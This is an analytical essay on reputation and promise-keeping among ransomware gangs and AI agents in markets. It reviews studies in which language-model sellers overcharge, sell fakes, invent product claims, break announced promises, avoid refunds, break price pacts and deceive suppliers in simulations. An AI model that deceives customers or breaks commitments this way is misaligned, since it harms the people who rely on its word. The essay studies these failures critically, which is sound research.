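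The failure rates in that example are invented, but any such fall in trust also makes honesty less profitable for the older gangs. If some of them respond by cheating, trust falls further.

Newcomers can also damage a particular gang's name, as CryptoWall's imitators could. GuidePoint notes that some use leaked software, including LockBit's, and may not know how to make it work, so a victim may blame LockBit for their mistakes. Gangs can create the same problem for themselves by admitting anyone, because the brand is then only as reliable as its least competent user. VECT promised every registered member of BreachForums, a large crime forum, the use of its software, negotiation platform and leak site.

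If newcomers are unreliable, well-advised victims may instead place more value on a gang's long record of returning files. Kurtis Minder, a negotiator who spoke to SC Magazine about Onyx, said he would use a gang's destruction of files to argue for a lower price. The two largest gangs, Qilin and The Gentlemen, together still listed a quarter of all victims in the third quarter, but leak-site counts are as poor a measure of trust here as they were for LockBit.

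Minder's view also supports the idea that breaking one promise can make victims doubt a gang's other promises. SC Magazine suggested that Onyx's failure to restore files might make victims doubt its promise not to publish their data. That doubt would be reasonable if Onyx had acted in bad faith, but less justified if it had been incompetent, since keeping a file off a website takes no encryption skill.

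### RUSI's doubts about AI's role

RUSI is sceptical about AI because, it argues, the ransomware business grew through new methods, such as targeting organisations that could afford larger ransoms and dividing the work among specialists, while the software changed little. Gangs already have more potential victims than they can handle, and an agent that finds more doesn't solve that problem. When CL0P broke into more than a thousand organisations through MOVEit, there were signs that it struggled to manage them all. In Black Basta's leaked chats, members discussed using ChatGPT for routine tasks such as writing phishing messages, debugging and checking stolen email addresses.

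Recent market history supports some of this caution. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* reports that the ten largest gangs' share fell from 71% to 56% during 2025, after several large affiliate programs closed or went quiet. It was back at 71% by early 2026. The latest shift toward smaller gangs could reverse too, and police pressure and quarrels between gangs can explain much of it without AI. Liska predicted a market of many small groups as early as 2022.

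RUSI expects criminals to adopt autonomous agents widely only if their existing methods become much less profitable. Those methods may already be somewhat less profitable, since most of Coveware's clients now refuse to pay, but a record number of attacks suggests that many gangs still find them worthwhile.

That argument applies best to people who run ransomware as a business. Clark estimates that an attacker who runs an agent on stolen AI accounts pays almost nothing, so an amateur can attempt an attack without a plan for collecting a ransom or returning the data. Even if such attacks earn nothing, they may reduce what later victims will pay for a key.

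## AI sellers in simulated markets: do they deal honestly?

JADEPUFFER's agent apparently had no key to give its first victim, so its attack is weak evidence of what an AI agent does when it could keep a promise but would earn more by breaking it. Researchers have studied that choice in simulated markets, where language models play the sellers and usually the buyers too. The researchers set the costs and prices, so they know how much a seller gains by cheating and can count how often each one does it.

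### Repairs the buyer cannot judge

A mechanic asked to fix a noisy car can do a cheap repair that doesn't cure the fault, replace a part that was fine, or tighten a bolt and bill for a new gearbox. The driver will notice if the noise comes back, but may never learn that the old part was fine or that the garage didn't fit a new gearbox. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for them even after paying. A gang's promise to delete stolen data is an extreme case.

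Erlei and Meub (2026) built a market of this kind from copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Each market has four sellers and four buyers. A buyer's problem is equally likely to be small or big, and only the seller learns which. The cheap treatment costs the seller $2 and cures only small problems, while the expensive one costs $6 and cures both kinds. A cure is worth $10 to the buyer. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and each buyer either picks a seller or stays out and collects $1.60. A buyer who picks a seller has to accept its treatment and its bill.

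The most profitable fraud is to give every buyer the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. This under-treats buyers with big problems and overcharges buyers with small ones.

In their prompts, Erlei and Meub gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximize their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximize the two sides' joint payoff. They ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of objective and market rules, and 15 markets of 16 rounds for most combinations.

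In the single-round markets, sellers with no objective and self-interested sellers always planned the full fraud. Fairness-minded sellers and those who maximized joint payoff almost never did, though some fairness-minded sellers gave buyers expensive treatments they didn't need. Buyers avoided every group except the sellers who maximized joint payoff, whose prices were very low. When a rule forced sellers to cure the problem, every buyer took part, but the self-interested sellers and those with no objective still overcharged.

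In the 16-round markets, competition pushed prices down and most buyers joined. Half of these markets gave each seller a fixed label, so a buyer could remember who had treated it badly, while the other half shuffled the labels every round. The table compares the results with those of a laboratory experiment of the same design that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran with people in 2011.

| Sellers | Under-treatment, shuffled labels | Under-treatment, fixed labels | Overcharging, shuffled labels | Overcharging, fixed labels |
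|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

Human sellers cheated often but not always, and they cheated less when buyers could recognise them. GPT-5.1 cheated close to 0% or 100% of the time in most conditions, depending on one sentence in its prompt.

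When labels were fixed, AI sellers with no objective under-treated less but overcharged more. Buyers notice under-treatment because their problem remains, but they can't see overcharging. Ransomware gangs similarly keep the promise victims can check more reliably than the one they can't. The evidence from AI sellers is shaky, however, because Erlei and Meub's analysis of what all the sellers intended to charge shows overcharging falling by about two percentage points when labels were fixed.

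Reputation may have had so little effect because everyone knew the market would end after round 16, and a known last round undermines cooperation from the start. The buyers also chose mainly by price and failed to punish fraud. Those facing self-interested sellers with fixed labels together earned about $55 per market, but would have earned $102 by staying out.

(With shuffled labels, Erlei and Meub report that the same buyers earned $160. That is hard to reconcile with the fraud rates. If sellers never cure a big problem, the whole market can earn at most $12 a round on average, but the reported total is about $15. The fraud rates therefore deserve more weight than the incomes.)

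If sellers must bill for the treatment they actually gave, a seller who earns the same profit on both treatments has no reason to choose the wrong one. A careful buyer could therefore have used profit margins to find honest sellers, but the GPT-5.1 buyers didn't. Under this billing rule, human sellers under-treated 53% of buyers with big problems, or 36% when buyers could recognise the sellers. GPT-5.1 sellers given no objective under-treated about 99% or more, whether or not buyers could recognise them.

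Honesty also cost the sellers money. Those instructed to maximize joint payoff charged so little that, without the billing rule, they lost about a dollar each per round. A business owner would probably not keep that instruction for long.

### Sellers with ratings

Online markets usually rely on ratings to deter dishonest sellers. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ratings in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to play ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. They ran each condition five times. The prompt made profit each seller's sole objective and allowed it to advertise any quality, whatever it produced. A good product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, while a poor one costs $2 and sells for $3. A seller earns $6 on a poor product sold as a good one, compared with $4 on a good product.

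With only ratings in place, about 46 of the 357 units sold per run were fakes, or 13%. Lei and colleagues conclude that the sellers exploited the weaknesses of the rating system without anyone telling them to. But by the paper's calculation, a profit-maximizing seller would have sold only fakes. Buyers had more than enough money to buy everything on offer, so every product sold whatever the seller's rating. A seller could have made $54 a round by selling nine fakes, but the average seller made about $12.

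These sellers therefore cheated much less than their instructions and incentives implied. They may have partly tended toward honesty by default, or responded to the prompt's statement that a higher rating might attract more buyers. They may also have calculated badly, since selling four good products honestly would have earned $16. The rate also varied, and 26% of listed units were fakes in the runs Lei and colleagues used for interviews.

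In the interviews, each seller chose between two options in a series of scenarios, and its answers did not feed into its later decisions. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close and delete its rating, every seller in every round chose to sell poor goods. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would drop an identity with many bad reviews and start again. In 43%, they said they would cheat at the start, before buyers could see any history, but in only 16% did they say they would cheat while ratings were delayed.

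In their answers about the final round, the AI sellers described an exit scam, and their written reasoning turned more towards deception in rounds eight to ten. Human sellers do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left. But the interview questions put to the AI sellers spelled out the dishonest option and its profit, so the answers show whether the sellers would accept a suggested fraud more than whether they would think of one themselves.

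In another version of the market, a seller could stake $8 on a claim of good quality. A buyer who received a fake could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake. The seller's expected profit on a staked fake is $6 minus $8 times the chance of a challenge, so honesty pays better once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Fakes fell from 46 to 14 per run, and buyers and sellers both earned more.

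Lei and colleagues also posted bad news in a channel where sellers could talk to each other, such as higher platform fees, a price war or a loan payment due in seven days. None of it changed any price or cost. With stakes available, sellers sold no fakes per run after the news about fees, one after the news about the loan and eight after the news of a price war. Lei and colleagues attribute the eight to squeezed profit margins, but margins hadn't changed, because the platform fixed all prices. Either the sellers reacted to news about prices they couldn't set, or five runs were too few to give a reliable average.

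### A penalty built from complaints

A platform seldom knows whether a seller's claims are true, so Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that uses only customers' complaints. They built markets from real product catalogues, with 30 AI merchants writing competing listings. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and could add more claims. False additions made a listing more attractive. When tested as buyers, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash all preferred a listing padded with invented features to an honest one for the same product at least 80% of the time.

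Asking for honesty did little. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims that merchants added were false, even though the prompt told them to list only genuine features. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings, including a polite request, a strict rule and an ethical appeal. Only a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a penalty made a large difference, and only for two models. Even with the warning, 48% of the claims added by GPT-4.1-mini and 43% of those added by Gemini-2.5-Flash were false.

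The prompts behind these figures gave contradictory instructions. One version of the competitive pressure told the merchant that its "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take as permission to ignore the honesty rule. The experiment therefore mostly shows which instruction a model follows when an operator tells it both to be honest and to beat competitors.

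The penalty works as follows.

1. Some misled buyers complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The platform sees only D, the merchant's overall complaint rate.

2. The platform estimates the rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, on the assumption that many merchants are nearly honest. It adds a margin and forgives everything below the total, τ. In the experiments, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and τ was 7.5%.

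3. Complaints above τ lower the merchant's reputation r, a number from 0 to 1 that the merchant sees as a star rating. The penalty is c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ), where c sets its overall strength and λ is about 3.6.

4. Reputation recovers a little each round. A merchant with a low rating makes fewer sales.

The penalty includes the term λr because buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. If 17.5% of a merchant's buyers complain, ten points more than the platform allows, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28c. An honest merchant with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. In the simulations, honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints.

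Yang and colleagues derived the rule by treating the merchant as a rational opponent who works out the most profitable response. Such a merchant would notice its rating fall, trace the fall to its false claims, and remove them if they cost more than they earned. A language model can fail at any of these steps. It may attribute the lost sales to a rival, or keep following an instruction in its prompt to match whatever rivals advertise.

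In one test, merchants received a neutral note about reviewing their work, either with or without the penalty. The penalty alone barely changed how much they invented. They changed their behavior only when their rating fell and they then received a different note saying that something they had changed in their last listing was hurting them. When a version of this note stayed in the prompt from then on, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When the prompt instead explained every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales, many merchants repeated this in their reasoning, but about half their added claims were still false.

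Yang and colleagues call the change self-interested honesty, but the merchants may simply have followed an order. The successful note told them to "Reverse that specific change this round", and the neutral note gave no comparable order. Giving the same order to merchants whose ratings had not fallen would help to separate the two explanations. The platform also can't add the note itself, because the merchant's operator controls the prompt. Without the note, the penalty still protects buyers by steering them away from liars, but it doesn't make the liars honest.

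Models were bad at exploiting a platform's tolerance for complaints. When Yang and colleagues told AI merchants that the platform forgave a small rate of complaints and that they should stay just below it, 47% to 77% of the merchants' claims were false and their ratings collapsed.

The method works only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. With the figures above, it fails if fewer than about 7.5% of misled buyers complain. A platform could therefore use it to police broken decryptors, but not secret copies of data.

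### Promises before a game

None of these sellers promised a particular buyer anything beyond what its listing claimed. Two papers by Jerick Shi, Terry Jingcheng Zhang and colleagues test explicit promises, using games in which each player's best choice often leaves the group worse off. In one, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 of enjoyment, and a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But if only one diner switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one, that diner gains $3.80 more and the others gain less.

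*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models. Each was told that it had publicly announced a move, saw what the others had announced, and then chose in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates of 29% for Qwen3-30B, 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64% for GPT-5 and 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke the promise 73% of the time when doing so would profit them without harming the group, and 38% of the time when the group would lose.

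This is weak evidence about promise-keeping because the researchers wrote the promises, each game lasted one round, and the prompt told the model to maximize its payout. Most models rarely mentioned that they were breaking a promise, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so the omission doesn't show that they overlooked it.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote their own announcements. They played ten rounds in groups of five, and after each round every player rated how much it trusted the others. Before each announcement, a player privately stated the move it intended to make. In the games with the most broken promises, players had already planned more than 90% of the breaches in these private statements.

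How often each model broke its announcements varied widely between games. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of them in the diners' game and 15% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that second game but 62% in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for the group.

Players that often broke their promises weren't always exploiting the others. In the diners' game, Llama players broke 98% of their promises, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which helped the others. GPT-5.2 players announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one.

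Some models became more truthful with experience. In the diners' game, Claude players broke every promise in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, both at first promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their promises were now true and their trust scores rose, but they behaved as selfishly as before. A seller could become honest in the same way, by no longer making promises it doesn't intend to keep.

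Llama players did poorly in groups with other models because they tended to act on what others announced. A single Llama among four Claude players earned $0.02 a round, while the Claude players averaged $2.62. A buyer's agent that treats announcements as commitments could lose money in the same way to sellers that don't consider their own announcements binding.

### Unpaid refunds and broken pacts

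Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which describes the original version, reports that every model had runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. Such an agent might leave a customer unpaid through incompetence.

Later models had more deliberate reasons for not paying. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer named Bonnie $3.50 for an expired Snickers bar and never sent it. It reasoned that every dollar counted and that answering more emails would cost more than the refund. In its end-of-year summary, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and put the savings at hundreds of dollars, though it may not have promised all of those refunds. It had instructions to "do whatever it takes"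 to maximize its bank balance.

In July 2026 Andon Labs placed vending machines run by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 side by side on a simulated San Francisco street and let the models email one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus then matched the lower price. The models could email complaints to "management", which never intervened.

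Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. It also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, Vending Times reports in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

These price pacts are the closest thing in the experiments to ransom deals, because no court would enforce a price-fixing agreement either. The players broke their agreements even though they had a year of trading ahead of them and could easily see from rivals' prices who had cheated. However, breaking a price-fixing pact is good for customers, so the number of broken agreements is weak evidence of how a model would treat a buyer.

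The latest results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), show that none of the three models colluded but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235.

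Futurism reports that Andon Labs designed some of the suppliers to exploit the models, and that GPT-5.1 did poorly mainly because it trusted its suppliers too much. The GPT-5.1 buyers in Erlei and Meub's market also kept buying from sellers that had cheated them. An operator that wants its agent to avoid being cheated may choose a more suspicious model, but these results don't show that such a model would also be more honest.

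### What kind of trader is an AI seller?

The GPT-5.1 sellers with a fairness or joint-payoff objective came closest to the commitment type, which keeps its promises whatever the incentives. Most of them treated buyers honestly, and some did so at a loss. But their commitment came from a sentence in the prompt that buyers couldn't see and the operator could delete. The probability that an AI seller is a commitment type is therefore largely the probability that its operator asked for honesty and hasn't since changed the prompt.

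The evidence on whether AI sellers respond to reputation is mixed. GPT-5.1 sellers given no objective under-treated fewer buyers when buyers could recognise them, and Claude players broke fewer promises after seeing the results of the first round. But the GPT-4o sellers passed up most of the available profit, and Yang and colleagues' merchants hardly reacted to falling ratings until they received a note with instructions.

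The experiments are also poor tests of patience. The sellers in Erlei and Meub's and Lei and colleagues' experiments knew when their market would end, so patience alone gave them no reason to be honest. Dal Bó and Fréchette varied the chance of another round in their experiments with people, but none of these experiments with models did. If AI sellers cheated less as that chance rose, that would be much better evidence that they value their reputation.

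On present evidence, an AI seller mostly pursues the goal its prompt sets, so it fits neither type. A recent or forceful instruction can outweigh both a general request for honesty and the seller's own financial interest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in one game and broke most of its promises in another, so a record that looks honest in one setting is weak evidence of honesty in another.

Models may also behave differently because they know or suspect the market isn't real. The vending models reportedly knew they were in a simulation. A model that thinks it is playing a game may lie more freely, as people do in poker, while one that thinks someone is testing its honesty may lie less. The bias could go either way, so the rates above are not estimates of how often AI sellers would cheat real customers. Petersson told PYMNTS that agents did worse in a real shop than in simulation, mainly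 because human customers created strange situations, but he was talking about business performance, not honesty.

The stakes were also small. Bonnie's refund was $3.50, and most of the other sums were only numbers in a prompt. A gang might gain a million dollars by selling stolen data. Larger sums would give a seller told to maximize profit more reason to cheat, but a model might also take more care when breaking a promise would clearly hurt somebody. These experiments don't vary the stakes enough to show which effect is stronger.

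AI companies have since released stronger models than any in the three market papers. Stronger models should be better at noticing when a lie lost them sales, which would make penalties like Yang and colleagues' more effective, but they should also be better at finding lies that nobody notices. The September vending results suggest that greater ability has not by itself made models honest with the people they trade with, at least when their task is to make as much money as possible. A shop can also switch to a newer model or rewrite its prompt without changing its name, and its old ratings would then describe how the previous model or prompt behaved.

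## Identity and escrow in AI agent commerce

A ransomware gang's brand gives it a reason to keep its promises, because under a new brand it would have to win trust again. An AI agent's name may be much easier to replace, because its operator can close one account, open another within minutes, and keep running the same software.

An agent's name doesn't guarantee that it will behave as it did before, since its operator can change the model or prompt behind it. A rival can also copy a trusted agent's name and description, as the Power Worm ransomware copied CryptoWall's ransom note.

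One operator can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call each running copy an instance, with its own user, history and tools, and note that instances of the same model may behave differently. An operator can run them all under one name, so that they share a track record as LockBit's affiliates did, or under separate names, which lets them give each other good reviews.

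### Newcomers pay for cheap names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large population of players who repeatedly meet at random and can change their names for free. A cheater can return under a new name, so the worst the others can do is treat it as a newcomer. That deters cheating only if newcomers do worse than established players. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and it means that honest newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a record.

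Friedman and Resnick proved that if players eventually leave and sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Similarly, in the reputation model, a new gang's first ransom has to be lower than its later ones.

A market can charge for names instead of treating newcomers worse until they build a reputation, but the charge drives away people who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick preferred free names that participants could not replace, and described an encryption scheme that gives each participant a single pseudonym.

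Suppose a seller saves 4 by not delivering, and a new identity costs 1. Cheating then earns it 3, minus the value of the record it abandons, so it delivers only if that record is worth more than 3. A seller with a worthless record will cheat every time. But if buyers pay slightly over 3 less for the first sale under any new name, the seller takes that discount again each time it changes its name, and cheating is no longer profitable.

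If the seller also posts a deposit of 6, which it forfeits if the buyer proves the default, cheating costs it 1 + W + 6d on average, where W is the value of its record and d is the probability of proof. Honesty is then more profitable when d is greater than (3 − W)/6. For a seller with no record, W is 0, so d must be above one half.

This assumes that buyers always know when a seller has cheated them, so the seller loses its name even if they can't prove it. If cheating comes to light only when there is proof, the seller loses its name, record and deposit only with probability d. Honesty is then more profitable when d is greater than 4/(7 + W).

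| Value of the seller's record | d needed if buyers always know | d needed if nobody knows without proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 |

A deposit can in principle make up for a low d, the chance that buyers can prove a secret default, but it has to be very large. If buyers can prove one secret default in a hundred, a seller with no record needs a deposit of 399 to deter it from defaulting to save 4.

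Honest sellers can lose deposits too. If buyers win false default claims with probability e, only the difference between d and e deters cheating. A buyer who receives the forfeited deposit also has a reason to invent a default, so it may be safer to pay it to someone else.

### When a good record makes cheating more profitable

In that example, the gain from cheating is 4 however good the seller's record is. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) instead models a gain that grows with trust, because a trusted agent attracts more business and so holds more customer money that it could steal.

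The agent has a rating and a maturity, which measures how much evidence supports the rating. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine v, the amount of business customers entrust to the agent each period. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of rating times maturity, so an excellent rating based on a few reviews brings in little business.

Each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. If it is honest, it earns a fee f on each unit of business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which affects its later rating. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the business entrusted to it, pays a fixed cost to start again, and enters the next period with a worse record. The market may also require a deposit equal to a share k of the business. A cheating agent forfeits the deposit, while an honest one bears a per-unit cost a each period because the money is tied up. As before,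 δ is the discount factor.

Gatta and colleagues prove that a better record is never worth less to the agent. It doesn't follow that a well-regarded agent is more likely to be honest. If ratings change very slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with the record when

(θ − k)(1 − δ) > f − ak.

Without a deposit, this becomes θ > f/(1 − δ). The right-hand side is the present value of earning the fee on the same business forever. A gang that collects a whole ransom and owes 90% of it to an affiliate is like an agent with θ = 1 and f = 0.1. The threshold for δ is then 0.9, which matches the one derived earlier for BlackCat.

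In the paper's baseline example, a cheating agent can take 70% of the business, while an honest one earns 6%. Starting again costs 0.05, and a new identity gets 1% of the maximum business. With a deposit cost of 0.03, one of the values the paper uses, its formulas give these results.

| Discount factor δ | Without a deposit, the agent cheats once its business exceeds | Smallest deposit that prevents cheating |
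|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 16% of the maximum | 32% of the business |
| 0.90 | 45% of the maximum | 8% of the business |
| 0.95 | it never cheats | none |

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the agent treats customers honestly while it is small and steals from them after it has grown. A deposit of 8% is then enough to deter an agent that could steal 70%, because the prospect of future fees provides most of the deterrence. Deterring an agent that ignored the future would take a deposit of about 61%.

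These figures come from the limiting case in which ratings don't move, so an agent that starts over is stuck with 1% of the maximum business. If it could rebuild its rating quickly, it would lose less by cheating. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. The formulas closely matched the results when ratings changed by about a thousandth each period, and became less accurate as ratings moved faster.

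They also compared lowering a cheating agent's rating under its existing name with forcing it to restart under a new one. A forced restart usually makes cheating profitable in fewer situations, because one bad period barely lowers a rating built on a long record. But in an open market, the operator would choose whichever option cost it less, so the threat of a restart is credible only if buyers refuse to deal with the old name.

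Even when deposits work, they make honest business less profitable, so honest agents spend less on quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, preferably in an asset the agent couldn't use profitably elsewhere.

The paper contains no data on real agents, and its most striking result depends on agents being impatient. With a 6% fee, the temptation to steal can't grow with an agent's record once its discount factor δ is above 0.94, even if the agent could steal everything. A busy agent's δ should be higher than that, unless its operator expects to shut it down soon. The danger is greater for agents that earn low fees on large sums and for those that can collect from many customers before anyone complains. The model rules out the second case by limiting theft to one period's business.

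### What an agent's identifier can prove

Chan and colleagues describe several tools that could make names harder to abandon. One is identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity needn't be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it in a dispute, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Binding can show a cheated buyer whom to pursue, but it doesn't show how the agent will behave.

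Certificates are claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a human supervises it. Someone buying a translation of a confidential document would want a certificate that the agent follows a procedure for deleting confidential information after use. That certificate gives the buyer little assurance if the operator can run different software or save the document before the agent receives it.

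Certifiers can also fail. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

An agent identifier would give each instance a unique number, cryptographically protected against imitation, and link that number to the instance's certificates and bound identity. It could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates to do parts of a job. But identifiers can be stolen, and logs of an agent's activity could help attackers choose targets.

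### ERC-8004, a public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed three-part standard for agent identifiers on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single organisation controls. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

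1. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing its services.

2. The Reputation Registry lets any account, except those of the agent's owner and operators, post a score with a label such as "quality" or "uptime".

3. The Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three main networks. Similarly, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves this part out because it was not yet meaningfully populated.

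The number is permanent, but the identity isn't, because the owner can replace the file, sell the token, or abandon it and register again. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity and distinguish it from an economic identity, which ties the agent to somebody who bears the consequences. Agents are also easy to register in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of the 32,343 registered agents.

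The ratings are easy to fake as well. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, and its built-in summary is a plain average. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single score of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average, which was 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, to zero. Even if scores were capped at 100, one more perfect rating would lift the typical agent rated on a 0–100 scale above 90. Posting a rating costs about 0.25 cents on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

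On each network, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of transfer that agents there use for purchases. A gang's reputation for returning files is much harder to fake, because somebody has to suffer an attack and pay.

Xiong and colleagues also traced who first put money into each reviewer's account. By that test, 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base belonged to coordinated groups. Without those reviewers, 86.8% of rated agents on Base would have no ratings left. The test probably flags some innocent reviewers, because companies that manage wallets for customers normally fund them all from one account, as Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. The lack of evidence behind the ratings is a firmer finding.

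Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of payment for every rating. That would stop the cheapest fake ratings, but an operator could still pay its own agent and recover the money. They also suggest using the median rating instead of the average and limiting the influence of each group of linked accounts.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes another limit, based on how much trust honest agents extend to others. A thousand fake agents that vouch for one another then gain no more influence than honest agents have given the group as a whole. The limit helps only if honest agents are careful about whom they trust.

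### Deposits, escrow and swaps

Escrow protects the current buyer's payment, whereas a bad rating only helps later buyers. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, provides escrow for agents' jobs. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, the client places the payment in a program, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the program pays the provider or refunds the client. Guarantors on criminal forums also held payments and decided who received them, but they did it by hand.

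The escrow program can guarantee that the money exists and that neither side can take it early. But an evaluator decides which side gets it, and the evaluator may be careless or colluding with one of them. Escrow therefore suits work that somebody can test, such as software that has to pass a set of checks.

For digital goods, a swap can work without an evaluator. The seller encrypts the data, sends it to the buyer and publishes a fingerprint of the key. The buyer locks the payment in a program that pays out only if the seller supplies a key matching the fingerprint before a deadline. Supplying the key also reveals it to the buyer, who can then decrypt the data. If the seller misses the deadline, the buyer gets the money back. Neither can take the other's property and leave, but the buyer still needs some assurance that the encrypted file contains what the seller advertised.

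Commitment devices like these can fail because of events outside the program. Chan and colleagues note that if a commitment depends on an agent taking some action later, the user may shut the agent down first. A deposit already locked in a program avoids that problem, so it is a stronger guarantee than an agent's stated intention.

### Which part of a ransom deal could use a swap

A decryption key is a digital good, so a ransom deal is a natural candidate for a swap. Zhang and colleagues propose one, adapted from earlier work by Vakilinia, Khalili and Li. The victim deposits the ransom plus an additional sum, called earnest money, in a program. The gang submits the key, and once the victim confirms that it works, the program pays the gang and returns her earnest money.

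The weak point is the victim's confirmation. Zhang and colleagues don't say what happens if she uses the key and then refuses to confirm. If she would get the ransom back and lose only the earnest money, the earnest money has to be larger than the ransom to deter her. The program could often check the key itself, because established ransomware usually locks its file keys with a public key, and a program can test whether a private key matches it. But even a correct key can't restore files destroyed by faulty software such as Onyx's.

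Zhang and colleagues also automate the haggling. The victim enters the most it would pay, and the gang enters the least it would accept. The software calculates a ransom in less than a tenth of a second, and neither side has to reveal its figure. They argue that both sides do best by entering their true figures, but this doesn't hold for every gang.

Suppose the victim would pay at most $1 million and the gang would accept no less than $800,000. If both enter those figures, the software sets the ransom at $1 million half the time and at zero the other half, and it assigns the files to the victim either way. The gang would receive $500,000 on average, less than its minimum, so it does better to overstate that minimum or walk away.

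A swap would protect the victim from a gang that takes the money and disappears. This is rare according to the Dutch police files, so victims of established gangs would benefit modestly and victims of unknown gangs would benefit more. Gangs might not agree to a swap, because a victim with a complete key is harder to charge twice. A human intermediary would also risk arrest, as happened to the alleged administrator of XSS.

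A swap can't secure the promise to delete stolen data, because the gang can't prove that it has no other copy. A deposit would have to be very large to deter a secret sale. In the earlier example, the data would sell for a $1 million profit and one in a hundred secret sales would be discovered. A gang with no valuable reputation to lose would then have to deposit about $100 million to remove the incentive to sell.

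Delayed payment could help a little when secrecy has an end date. A law firm protecting an unannounced merger could leave the ransom in escrow until the announcement and take it back if the documents appeared earlier. That would discourage the gang from publishing the documents, but not from selling them to a buyer who would keep them secret.

### Who answers for an agent's broken contract

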